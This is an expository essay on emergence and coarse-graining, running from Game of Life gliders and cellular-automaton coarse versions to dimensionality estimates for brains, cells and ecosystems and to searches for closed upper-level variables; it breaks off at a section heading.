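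In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a group of five living cells that returns to the same shape after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. We can describe it by its position, direction and stage in this cycle instead of by its cells. An upper level made of these descriptions needs one for each glider, so a thousand gliders need a thousand. It is closed only while the gliders stay apart or we know the outcome of every collision. Random starting grids also contain irregular patches that a list of gliders leaves out.

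Gliders can carry signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. A pattern called a glider gun sends out a steady stream of gliders. If an input stream crosses it at a right angle and colliding gliders destroy each other, the gun's gliders get through only where the input has gaps. This inverts the input, so it is a NOT gate. If we send signal A across the inverse of signal B, A's gliders survive only where B is 1, which gives an AND gate. Patterns called eaters absorb the stray gliders. Conway proved that such gates can form a universal computer, which can run any program.

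### Derivable only by simulation

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau uses the Game of Life to define *weak emergence*. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if the parts cannot have that kind of property and we can derive it from complete facts about the parts only by simulating the parts step by step.

He contrasts Life with a rule under which a dead cell comes to life if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then becomes a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps. We can therefore calculate the square's size after 1,000 steps, which is 4,004,001 cells, without simulating each step.

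Bedau thinks no such shortcut exists for the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Life. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders, and he writes that we have to run the game to find out whether the growth ever stops. It stops after 1,103 steps. Bedau's definition concerns all the derivations that exist, including any that people haven't found. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

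Small changes to the rule can produce very different behaviour. If survival requires exactly three living neighbours, every pattern quickly shrinks to a few still or blinking remnants. If birth and survival both require exactly two, nearly every pattern spreads as a chaotic mass. Bedau found these regularities by running the rules, and he considers the behaviour weakly emergent because only a simulation gives the exact pattern.

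Weak emergence differs from closure. In the Ehrenfest model, the number of molecules in the left chamber is closed, but its average is not weakly emergent because a short formula gives that average at any later time. The R pentomino's final state is weakly emergent on Bedau's account, even though nobody has supplied an upper-level law for it.

Closure can even count against weak emergence. Simulating a program bit by bit takes far less computation than simulating the electrons in the chip, so the bits provide a shortcut to the program's output relative to the electrons, though there may be no shortcut relative to the bits. Bedau accepts that weak emergence depends on the choice of lower level, but says that, in his experience, it is only an abstract possibility for a property to be emergent relative to one lower level and not another. A computer seems to provide an actual example.

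### Simpler versions of complicated rules

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict it with substantially less work than running it. He suggested that many natural systems are irreducible and that this is why scientists struggle to model them. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists usually want only coarse information, which may be predictable even when the details are not.

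*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* tests this more fully, using the simplest automata. Their cells form a line, and each cell is black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

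Their method groups the line into blocks of N cells and gives each block one coarse value. It then looks for a rule that acts on the coarse values. For every starting line, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and running the coarse rule for one step. This is closure in an exact form, without probabilities. These are some of the results:

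| Original rule | Cells per block | Coarse value of a block | Coarse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | Black if the two cells match | 150 |
| 146 | 3 | Black if all three cells are black | 128 |
| 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | Number of cars: 0, 1 or 2 | A three-colour traffic rule |
| 110 | 5 | Black for one pattern that the rule can never produce | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they had failed on these only because their computing power was limited. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched every two-colour coarse-graining with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, but none for those 16 rules. Nobody has proved that the 16 have no coarse version.

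Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but its coarse version, rule 128, is very simple, since a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. The upper level is closed, and it is extensive because a line of three million cells still has a million coarse variables. It is closed for a different reason than a computer memory is. Changing one cell under rule 146 can cause differences that spread without limit, but if the change leaves the coarse values the same, the differences never affect those values.

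But the coarse rule covers very little of what happens. If the starting line is random, one block in eight is entirely black. After three steps the proportion is one in 512, and after six steps one in 32,768. The upper level soon becomes almost entirely white, and it is easy to predict because it leaves out the complicated patterns that the cells below continue to form.

Rule 110 is a stronger test because it can run any program, so no general method can answer every question about its future. Its coarse version turns every cell white after one step, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial. They found a better case in a 14-colour automaton that can also run any program. When the unspecified entries in its rule table are filled in suitably, it has a four-colour coarse version in which nothing changes. This version tracks three types of lasting structure and ignores everything else. A process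 can therefore be irreducible in its details but predictable in some of its large-scale features, though we can't freely choose which ones.

Coarse versions are far more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules have a two-colour coarse version. Only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules does, although these are the same size as the rules for the blocks. This is because a large table built from a short rule is full of regularities. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture from numerical experiments that almost every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough, but they have not proved it.

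### Does it matter that people designed computers?

Magnets and convection rolls organise themselves, whereas engineers arranged the parts of a computer so that its bits would form a closed level. A critic might therefore say that a computer is evidence only of what engineers can build. If emergence has to be spontaneous, a computer memory does not qualify, although each of its cells acquires its two states through an instability.

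Closure does not depend on how a system came about, so the bits would be just as closed if the chip had grown by itself. But engineers chose the upper-level variables in advance and discarded circuits that failed to preserve them, so the success of computers does not show how often such levels arise in nature.

The Game of Life is a mixed case. Conway chose its rule, and building a computer in it takes a careful arrangement of guns and eaters, but gliders and blinkers appear by themselves from random starting grids.

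DNA is the best reply to the critic, because nobody designed it. Polanyi accepted that natural selection had established its sequences, and pointed out that their origin doesn't affect whether they can work as a code. Selection can also favour the stability that a long list of variables needs. Schrödinger argued that lineages with easily altered genes tend to die out, so species accumulate stable genes. How the first genetic sequences arose is still unknown. Pattee explains that the problem is hard because genes can direct the making of proteins only with the help of proteins that the cell has already made.

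## Do brains, cells and ecosystems have low-dimensional upper levels?

We can check which upper-level variables of a program or cellular automaton are closed because we know its rule. We have no such rule for a brain, a cell or a pond of microbes, so biologists record thousands of neurons, genes or species and try to infer how many variables the upper level needs.

*Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (Bauer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of physicists who study living systems and met at a workshop in Bangalore that summer. They disagree about the answer. Some look for a short list of variables hidden in the data, while others think living things really do use many dimensions and benefit from having them.

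### Estimating a dimension from a recording

Recording N neurons at one moment gives N numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. The point moves as the activity changes, so a long recording gives a cloud of points. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance λ along each direction measures the spread of the points. Two neurons that always rise and fall together add only one wide direction.

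There are two common ways to turn the list of variances into a single number. One is to count how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the total variance, usually 90%. The other is the *participation ratio*:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, this gives 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single non-zero variance would give 1.

The participation ratio can be far smaller than the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance. Suppose that one component has a variance of 50 and a thousand others have 0.05 each. The participation ratio is about 4, but reaching 90% of the variance takes 801 components. The participation ratio barely depends on how many weak components there are if their total variance stays the same. With a million of them instead of a thousand, it would still be about 4, while the number needed to reach 90% would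 rise to 800,001.

Several features of an experiment can distort both estimates. Random noise in each neuron raises them because it adds variance in every direction. If 100 neurons carry a two-dimensional signal with a variance of 50 in each dimension, adding noise with a variance of 1 to every neuron raises the participation ratio from 2 to about 7.5, and the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance from 2 to 80. Experimenters can remove much of this effect by presenting each stimulus twice and keeping only the part of the response that recurs.

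Short recordings lower the estimated dimension, since T moments cannot reveal more than T − 1 dimensions. The true participation ratio of 1,000 neurons with independent, equally large fluctuations is 1,000, but a recording of 1,000 independent moments gives about 500. Recording too few neurons also lowers the estimate. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) reports that the dimension in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons recorded, and more steeply between trials than while the rats were responding to a stimulus. Still, *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that tens of neurons were enough to identify the main patterns of shared activity in the visual cortex of monkeys.

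The task also limits how many dimensions an experiment can find. If an experimenter shows an animal 32 images, the average responses cannot span more than 32 dimensions, even if the brain could distinguish millions of images.

Principal components also overstate the dimension when the activity lies on a curve. For example, many neurons might each respond most strongly to one compass heading, with a bell-shaped response whose standard deviation is about 11 degrees. The heading then determines all of their activity, so one number is enough to describe it. But as the animal turns through a full circle, the point representing the activity traces a loop that bends through many directions. The participation ratio is about 12, and reaching 90% of the variance also takes 12 components. The rotated image of convection rolls, which needed 47 patterns to describe one angle, has the same problem.

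### Motor cortex

Much of the evidence for low dimension comes from the motor cortex, the part of the brain most responsible for skilled voluntary movement. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 45 to 91 units (a unit is one neuron or a few close together) in three monkeys that performed wrist movements and grasping tasks. A single unit's activity in one task correlated little with its activity in another. But in each task, twelve components accounted for about 73% of the variance, and one task's twelve components captured about 83% as much variance in a second task as that task's own twelve did. Gallego and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex may produce many movements by combining a fairly stable set of patterns.

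They chose twelve dimensions themselves, although their results were similar with anything from eight to fifteen. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* used the 90% rule instead and found two to four dimensions in each single task. Pooling all the tasks raised the number to about five in the motor cortex and eight in the premotor cortex, which lies in front of it.

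In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a physically simple task must produce simple activity. Two monkeys pushed forward on a fixed handle to move a Pac-Man icon up and down so that it followed a scrolling path of dots. The force on the handle set the icon's height, so one number described what the monkeys did. Four components accounted for 90% of the variance in the activity of the muscles' motor units, but more than 75 were needed to account for 90% in the motor cortex. The cortical analysis used 1,257 neurons from one monkey and 864 from the other.

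The researchers attribute the difference to the monkeys' use of several skills. When the force has to change slowly, a monkey can keep correcting its errors. Fast changes leave no time for that, so the monkey has to produce a practised pattern in advance. The researchers measured how far the cortex used the same dimensions for different tasks, on an index from 0 (no shared dimensions) to 1 (all shared). The overlap between steady forces and fast oscillations was only 0.14 in one monkey and 0.35 in the other. Between slow oscillations and slow ramps, which probably use the same skill, it was 0.81 in both monkeys. On this view, Gallego and colleagues found shared patterns because their tasks called for similar skills.

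Natural movement may need even more dimensions. In *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, Styr, Qi and colleagues (2026) recorded from the wing area of the motor cortex in five bats as they flew around a room. On one flight path with 203 units, the first ten components explained about half the variance, and 75 were needed to explain 90%. The dimension stayed high when the analysis included only the most consistent units, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But a method that counts only the activity that units share gave about 20 dimensions on average and at most 28, so some of the 75 probably reflect activity specific to single units.

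### Visual cortex and a million neurons

The best-known high-dimensional case is the visual cortex. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice viewing 2,800 natural images at least twice each. The variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n. With 10,000 components, this slow decline would give a participation ratio of 58, but it would take about 3,800 components to reach 90% of the total variance.

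*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that the dimension Stringer and colleagues measured grew with the number of images the mice saw, from about 30 for 32 images to on the order of 1,000 for 2,800. The larger figure is therefore better evidence that the cortex can use many dimensions than of the maximum number it can use.

A later reanalysis, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, disputes the slow decline. It uses new methods for separating signal from noise when a dataset has more neurons than trials, and finds that the later components shrink faster than 1/n, which makes the code substantially lower-dimensional. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) reports a similarly long tail in the human visual cortex, along dimensions that different people largely share. Random noise would not be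 shared across brains, so at least part of the tail must be signal.

The largest recording so far covers about a million neurons across the cortex of mice that ran, groomed or moved as they liked. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, found that sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half the variance in neural activity. But the number of dimensions with a reliable signal kept rising as they included more neurons. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports thousands of dimensions, more than 90% of them unconnected to the animals' movements or to what they sensed. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that these unconnected dimensions may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but he does not know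 what they do.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, found that the dimension levels off. They used recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that saw only a grey screen, and wrote the participation ratio in terms of the variances and covariances of the neurons:

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

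Here v measures how unequal the neurons' variances are, m is the average covariance between two neurons, and s is how much the covariance differs from pair to pair, all relative to the average variance. If v = 1, m = 0.01 and s = 0.05, then 300 neurons give a dimension D of 108, 10,000 give 357, and a million give 384. D stays below 385 however many neurons we add, because even weak correlations add up over many pairs.

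In the real data, D levelled off once the sample reached a few thousand neurons, though it was still in the hundreds or higher. Dahmen and colleagues checked this kind of extrapolation on separate recordings from the frontal cortex. They predicted the dimension of up to 10,000 neurons from a sample of 275, and the predictions agreed well with direct measurements.

They also explain what sets the level. In their network models,

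D/N = (1 − R²)²,

where R measures how strongly the neurons drive one another, and the network becomes unstable at R = 1. The dimension is about 13% of the number of neurons at R = 0.8, but only 3.6% at R = 0.9. They estimate that R was above 0.8 in 93% of the activity states they identified. In this range, a small change in R has a large effect on the dimension, and the measured dimension did differ by about half or more between states of the same animal. So a region of the brain does not have a single fixed dimension, even when the animal is given no task.

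Dahmen and colleagues point out that the two studies measure different things. The participation ratio gives little weight to weak components, whereas Manley and colleagues counted every component with a reliable signal. Levelling off and unbounded growth can therefore both be true of the same brain, as in the example with one strong component and a million weak ones.

### Do the two sides mean the same thing by "dimension"?

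*Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) argues that the dispute over whether neural activity is low- or high-dimensional comes mostly from using one word for different quantities. The *ambient* dimension is the number of recorded neurons. The *embedding* dimension is the number of independent straight directions the activity spans, which principal component analysis estimates. The *intrinsic* dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, possibly curved, where the activity lies. A sheet of paper folded into an origami crane has an embedding dimension of three and an intrinsic dimension of two.

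In Perich's example from the brain, researchers recorded more than 100 grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat explores. About six components accounted for most of the activity. Within those six dimensions, the activity lay on the surface of a doughnut shape, where two coordinates specify a position. Those two coordinates are enough to work out where the animal is, but other brain regions that receive these signals may depend on how the surface is folded within the six dimensions.

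This removes only some of the disagreement. The two analyses of the mouse visual cortex use the same kind of dimension and still have different results. Amematsro and colleagues also disagree with the earlier motor studies about whether different skills reuse the same dimensions, and redefining the word would not settle that. Perich takes no side on any particular brain region, but expects both the embedding and intrinsic dimensions to turn out higher than early studies suggested, because those studies used such restricted tasks.

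*A mechanism for the emergence of low-dimensional structures in brain dynamics* (Runfola, Petkoski and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation of how low dimension arises. In its simulated networks, fast oscillations averaged out over time, leaving a few slow variables. This resembles Haken's slaving principle, which also needs a gap between fast and slow rates.

### Cells

A cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, RNA and other molecules, and their amounts describe its state. Kaneko (2026), in *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling*, restates an evolutionary argument that this state can change easily in only a few directions. A well-adapted cell has to recover from random fluctuations and from changes in its surroundings, so its state must tend to return after a disturbance in most directions. If this tendency were strong in every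 direction, mutations could hardly change the cell and it could not evolve any further. The state should therefore remain easy to change in a few directions.

One soft direction can account for most of a cell's variation. Suppose a cell has 1,000 independent directions of change and a random push of the same typical size acts on each. The cell moves until the restoring pull balances the push, so its displacement is the push divided by the strength of the pull. If the strength is 10 in 999 directions and 0.1 in the last, the cell typically moves 100 times as far in the soft direction as in any other. The variance there is 10,000 times as large and makes up 91% of the total. The participation ratio is 1.2, although the state still has 1,000 variables.

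Kaneko's group tested the argument on simulated cells with about a thousand reacting chemical components. They let the reaction networks mutate, kept the cells that grew fastest in one environment, and then exposed the evolved cells to many other environments. Principal component analysis showed that the changes in their chemical composition lay close to a low-dimensional surface. Simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off gave the same result.

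Researchers found a similar reduction in real cells when they measured gene activity in the bacterium *E. coli* as it evolved in the laboratory, and this helped them predict how the bacteria would evolve next. Kaneko also cites low-dimensional responses of bacteria to stress and antibiotics. These experiments are stronger evidence than a recording made during a single task because they vary the conditions.

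But the argument concerns the largest changes, and a small change can matter more. A gene for an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic may contribute almost nothing to the total variance and still determine whether the cell survives. Kaneko accepts that predicting specific behaviour or designing a medicine requires the details, and he offers the low-dimensional approach for understanding what cells have in common. He also says that no one has yet established a procedure for cells that does what the renormalisation group does for magnets.

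In the workshop collection by Bauer and colleagues, Sidhartha Goyal describes a model that infers a hidden low-dimensional state controlling how a cell develops. The number of dimensions it needed depended on how many final cell types were possible, so a description of one choice between two types would need more dimensions to cover a whole body. The group of another participant, Aneta Koseska, found that cells need a memory of earlier signals to respond correctly to signals that change over time. Models with few variables can reproduce this, but she argues that a large network of molecules separates the responses to different signals more reliably.

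Even a cell state known to be low-dimensional can be hard to find in data. The daily clock in mammalian cells runs through a cycle, so its states should form a circle. Shaon Chakrabarti reports that a neural network recovered the circle from RNA levels averaged over many cells, but not from single cells, where random fluctuations hid it. These fluctuations come from the cells themselves, so better instruments would not have solved the problem.

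### Ecosystems

An ecologist who counts the cells of each microbial species is coarse-graining the community, because a species usually contains many *strains*, variants with slightly different genes. Suppose a species has two strains and 1,000 cells in total. If both strains grow at a rate of 1 per day, there will be about 2,720 cells a day later, whatever the mix. If an antibiotic lowers the second strain's rate to 0.5, the total will be about 2,610 when the first strain makes up nine-tenths of the initial cells, but about 1,760 when the second strain does. With the antibiotic, the species count is no longer closed, because predicting the next day's total also requires knowing the mix of strains.

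In 2022 Jacob Moran and Mikhail Tikhonov proposed a general way to test such groupings, using simulated microbes that compete for resources. A grouping is good enough for a particular experiment if the outcome is reproducible when only the groups, and not the exact strains, are specified. They found that a grouping could pass this test even if it put together strains that function differently. In their model, a greater variety of strains could make a community easier to coarse-grain. The two-strain example suggests one way this could work. If competition quickly restored the same mix after every disturbance, the species count would be enough even with the antibiotic present.

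Grouping strains by species does not always work in real communities. In a study also published in 2022, Akshit Goyal and colleagues followed ten microbial communities from pitcher plants in the laboratory for more than 300 generations. Strains of the same species continued to live side by side, but most of them were not interchangeable. A strain's numbers often rose and fell more closely in step with strains of another species than with strains of its own. On average, strains began to behave differently once their genomes differed by about 100 base pairs. This is evidence against using species as the upper-level variables in those communities, though grouping the strains that rise and fall together might still give a shorter description.

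The immune system raises a similar problem. Andreas Tiffeau-Mayer notes that a person's trillion or so lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, carry more than a hundred million different receptors. Biologists can shorten this list considerably by grouping receptors that bind the same target, but there are still too many groups to determine all the constants of a model from present data.

Other theorists ignore the details of individual species and describe a typical community. In 1972 Robert May treated the effects of species on one another as random numbers. Suppose that each species, left alone, returns to its normal abundance at a rate of 1. A large community is then almost certainly stable if

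σ√(SC) < 1,

where S is the number of species, C is the fraction of pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction. With 100 species and a tenth of the pairs interacting, σ must be less than 0.32. With 1,000 species, it must be less than 0.1. As with the theory of a typical Hopfield network, three numbers are enough to say whether the community will be stable, but not which species will increase after a disturbance.

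In the Bangalore collection, Jacopo Grilli defends this approach by arguing that a community, unlike an individual organism, has no fitness of its own for evolution to maximise. He expects general patterns to appear because so many interacting details average out. Akshit Goyal takes seriously biologists' objection that real ecosystems are not random. In his group's preliminary simulations, communities that started with random interactions stayed diverse as they evolved, but their interactions became highly structured and the surviving strains had strongly correlated traits. Evolution could therefore make an ecosystem more regular without reducing the number of strains.

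### From a dimension to an upper level

The dimension of activity measured during one task can be much smaller than the number of variables the upper level needs. Suppose a neuroscientist records from a Hopfield network that stores 100 memories, but her task makes it recall only three of them. The activity will span about three dimensions, although predicting what the network does from an arbitrary starting state requires the overlap of that state with each of the 100 memories. She would have to give the network different tasks to reveal the other 97 dimensions, because recording for longer or from more neurons during the same task would not reveal them.

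That is roughly what has happened with the motor cortex, where the number of dimensions rose when researchers pooled tasks, and rose much further when they used a task that required several skills. The studies also differed in their methods and numbers of neurons, so we cannot treat the results as one growing series. But the results give little reason to think that the motor cortex has a short list of variables that covers everything an animal can do.

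An animal's surroundings can also change the number of dimensions needed to describe its behavior. Greg Stephens reports that the posture of the worm *C. elegans* varies mainly along four directions, and that its movement while foraging is chaotic, with seven dimensions. Six more dimensions appear when the worms forage among bacteria instead of on an empty plate, and a certain mutation removes them.

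High dimension does not settle the question either, because it does not show whether a few dimensions can be forecast without the rest. In the million-neuron recordings, sixteen dimensions hold half the variance, and thousands of others carry reliable signals. If those others do not help to forecast the sixteen, the sixteen are closed and form a small upper level, and the rest are detail. Otherwise, an upper-level description of the mouse's brain has to include at least some of the others.

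To find out, an experimenter could collect moments when the sixteen variables have nearly the same values and test whether the rest of the activity improves a forecast of what those variables do next. She would have to repeat this over many tasks, and preferably disturb the other activity directly. Recordings of walking flies hint that she might find an improvement. Stephens notes that the influence of the past on the flies' movements fades as a power law, much more slowly than a few variables without memory would normally allow. One proposed explanation is that the fly's internal states keep changing. If so, a list of the fly's postures may be short, but it leaves out something that affects the fly's next step.

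## Why does emergence become non-trivial when the upper level needs many variables?

There are three reasons to think emergence becomes a harder and more interesting problem when the upper level needs many variables. First, the variables may be hard to find, and someone has to choose, say, sixteen of them before we can test whether their current values predict their future ones. In a magnet the choice is easy, because the symmetry between up and down leads directly to the magnetisation. Second, the upper level is large enough to have a structure of its own. Third, in some systems nobody can list in advance the variables that a future description will need. Critics answer that an upper level with so many variables leaves out too little of the lower-level detail to count as emergent.

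### Ten billion ways to group sixteen states

Four on–off units have 16 joint states. There are 10,480,142,147 ways to sort 16 states into blocks, and each is a possible coarse-graining. A computer that checked a billion a second would finish in about ten seconds. Five units have 32 states and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ groupings, which would take the same computer about four billion years.

Symmetry can greatly shorten the search. If swapping any two of the four units leaves the rule unchanged, the number of active units must be closed, because such swaps can turn any state into any other state with the same number of active units. This number has five possible values, which we can group in only 52 ways. A spin glass or a piece of cortex has no such symmetry, and neither did the irregularly wired network of 100 units, whose number of active units was not closed.

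Even after someone has found the upper-level variables, the rule that computes them from the lower level can also be hard to write down. Carroll and Parola distinguish "direct" emergence, in which a short formula turns the lower-level state into the upper-level one, from "incompressible" emergence, in which the shortest rule is not much shorter than a list of cases. The Earth's centre of mass is direct, since it is an average over the Earth's particles. A glider in the Game of Life is their example of incompressible emergence, because a definition of a glider cannot be much shorter than a picture of its cells. They think this distinction captures part of what people mean when they call emergent behaviour surprising.

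An upper level with many variables can still be easy to find. The velocity field of a turbulent fluid may take a billion numbers to describe, but the same averaging formula gives the velocity at every point. Finding the upper level is hard when the system has many variables and its parts also differ from one another.

### Searching for closed variables

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, turned the search for closed levels into a calculation. They measure how far an upper level is from being closed by how much the lower level's past improves the forecast:

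dependence = H(next upper state, given the upper level's past) − H(next upper state, given the lower level's past too).

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the four-state system where state 2 stays in its block with probability 0.6, the dependence is 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 bits while the system is in block A. The upper level is informationally closed when the dependence is zero. Barnett and Seth look for the coarse-graining with the lowest dependence for each number of upper-level variables.

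They did this for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. The candidate upper-level variables are also weighted sums of the lower-level ones. Choosing m of them from n lower-level variables means setting m(n − m) independent numbers, which is 18 for six variables out of nine and 2,500 for 50 out of 100. The computer starts from a random choice, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the dependence does not rise, and repeats.

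Barnett and Seth's test case had nine variables in three groups. Variables 1 and 2 influence each other and the second group, variables 3 to 6, which influences the third, variables 7 to 9. No influence runs backwards. They ran 100 searches for each size of upper level, from one variable to eight. Exactly closed levels existed only at size two (variables 1 and 2) and size six (variables 1 to 6). Adding a variable can therefore make the description worse. For example, adding variable 3 to the first pair destroys closure, because variable 3 depends on variables 4, 5 and 6.

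The first pair also shows why we cannot always collect upper-level variables one at a time. Neither variable is closed by itself, because each affects the other. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already made the general point that a set of upper-level variables can be highly independent of the lower level while its individual members are less so. If a closed level needs a million variables, testing them one at a time might find nothing.

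If a system's next state depends only on its present one, closure imposes as many conditions as there are numbers to choose in defining the upper level, and Barnett and Seth expect closed levels of every size. In their example, the next state depends on the last seven states, so there are seven conditions for every number, and exact closure is unusual unless something special produces it. The example had two closed levels only because Barnett and Seth had left out certain connections. For real systems, they propose looking for levels that are nearly closed.

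So far, Barnett and Seth's method could handle only about 20 lower-level variables in a day on a workstation, or about 100 with a shortcut that first minimises a simpler quantity. Adding variables also creates more false optima where the search gets stuck. Searching only among weighted sums could miss a variable that follows a curve, such as an animal's compass heading. A dependence of zero also does not guarantee useful forecasts, since pure noise passes this test, as it did in work by Rosas and colleagues.

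Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, applied the method to brain-wave recordings from 14 people, each awake and then under one of three anaesthetics. They estimated the activity of 46 brain regions and searched for upper levels of two to nine variables, 100 times for each size. Different searches of the same recording sometimes found different upper levels that were nearly equally good, so the data did not always determine a single set of variables.

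Under propofol and xenon, the best upper levels were closer to closed than in waking people, but the searches were less consistent in the variables they selected. Almost none of these participants reported an experience afterwards. Under ketamine, which produced dream-like experiences, the upper levels were further from closed. Milinkovic and colleagues therefore warn against treating closure as a measure of consciousness. The groups had only four or five people each.

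In *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*, Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a simulation of five connected brain regions. Upper levels were furthest from closed when the coupling between regions and the noise within them were in balance, which is where other measures of neural complexity usually peak. So a brain may be most organised when no small set of variables comes close to predicting its own future.

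### Room for a structure of its own

A single on–off variable with a fixed rule has four possible rules: stay the same, switch, always turn on, or always turn off. Ten such variables have 1,024 joint states. A rule assigns a next state to each one, so there are 1,024^1,024 possible rules, a number with 3,083 digits. With enough variables, a rule can run any program that fits in them, as a computer does with its memory.

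A large upper level can also contain smaller ones. Barnett and Seth prove that if one level is closed with respect to the molecules, and a coarser level is closed with respect to that one, then the coarser level is also closed with respect to the molecules. In their example, the closed group of six contains the closed pair. We can therefore search a large upper level for coarser closed levels, whereas an upper level that is a single magnetisation leaves little to coarse-grain.

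The interactions among upper-level variables can differ from those among the parts. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, discusses couplings that act on three or more elements at once and cannot be broken down into pairwise ones. If several elements interact with a shared partner and we leave that partner out of the description, they can appear to be coupled as a group. Conversely, adding a variable can turn a group coupling into pairwise ones. Some of the structure in a large upper level may therefore come from our choice of variables.

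Tozzi (2026), in *A geometric scaling between collective organizations and interaction-space dimension*, asks how many distinct forms of collective organisation a system can have. He treats each setting of the interactions between the parts as a point in a space with one dimension for each independent parameter. Two forms of organisation count as distinct only if their points are at least a distance ε apart. If all the possible settings lie within a region of width R, the number of distinct forms N obeys

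N ≤ C (R/ε)^d,

where d is the number of dimensions and C depends on the geometry. In Tozzi's example, a group of moving agents has interactions with a strength, a range and a directional part, so d is 3. If R is ten times ε and we leave C aside, there can be at most 1,000 forms. With six parameters the limit would be a million. Adding more agents with the same kind of interaction does not raise it.

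This is only an upper limit, and Tozzi acknowledges that the inequality is a known result about packing points into a space. The bound counts the parameters of the interactions, which act as constants in the upper-level law, not the variables in the upper-level state. A Hopfield network with fixed couplings is a single point in Tozzi's space, but it can settle into any of its 100 memories. The bound supports the idea that new kinds of interaction allow new kinds of order, but it does not show that adding upper-level variables does so.

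### Variables that nobody can list in advance

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators distinguish an unpredictable system from an "unprestatable" one. In an unpredictable system we know which variables matter but not which values they will take, while in an unprestatable system we cannot list all the variables in advance. They argue that evolution is unprestatable because organisms keep finding new uses for existing features and new ways of living, which then affect what evolves next.

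Andrea Palessandro examines this claim mathematically in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*. His two models have the same lower level, an endless row of bits numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. An observer wants to forecast bit 0. The other bits never change, but at each step a separate mechanism, the *context*, may copy one of them into bit 0. Otherwise, bit 0 becomes 0.

The observer needs to know bit 0 and whichever bits the context will pick during the forecast. If the context will pick bits 2, 5 and 2 again over the next three steps, the observer needs bits 0, 2 and 5 and can ignore the others. The upper level for now consists of these three bits, and it changes as the context moves on.

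In the first model, the context picks bit 1, then bit 2, then bit 3, and so on. The list of relevant variables keeps changing, but we can write down the whole schedule in advance.

In the second model, the context is a computer that runs every possible program, giving each a turn so that none waits forever. Program n receives the number n as its input, and when it finishes, the context picks bit n. Bit n therefore becomes relevant if and only if program n eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can decide which programs stop, so no general method can decide which bits the observer will ever need. An observer who waits long enough will learn that a bit matters, if it does, but cannot learn by waiting that a bit will never matter.

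The result requires an infinite system. In a finite deterministic system, the context must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so an observer can follow it until then and list every bit it selects. But this can take too long in practice. A context of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and stepping through them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Palessandro accepts that such a system could be unprestatable for any real observer, though not in his strict sense.

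The second model supports only part of Kauffman's claim. The candidates are the numbered bits, so the observer knows them from the start and only lacks a way to tell which will matter. Palessandro shows separately that an infinite system has too many candidate coarse-grainings for any list of finitely described variables to include them all. He notes that most of these coarse-grainings have no physical meaning, so the result does not show that the useful ones cannot be listed.

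The second model also does not need a large upper level at any one time. A forecast three steps ahead needs at most four bits. The difficulty comes from the endless supply of candidate variables. An observer could avoid ever revising the list of variables by keeping every bit and the context, but that list would be the entire lower level.

### The case for compression

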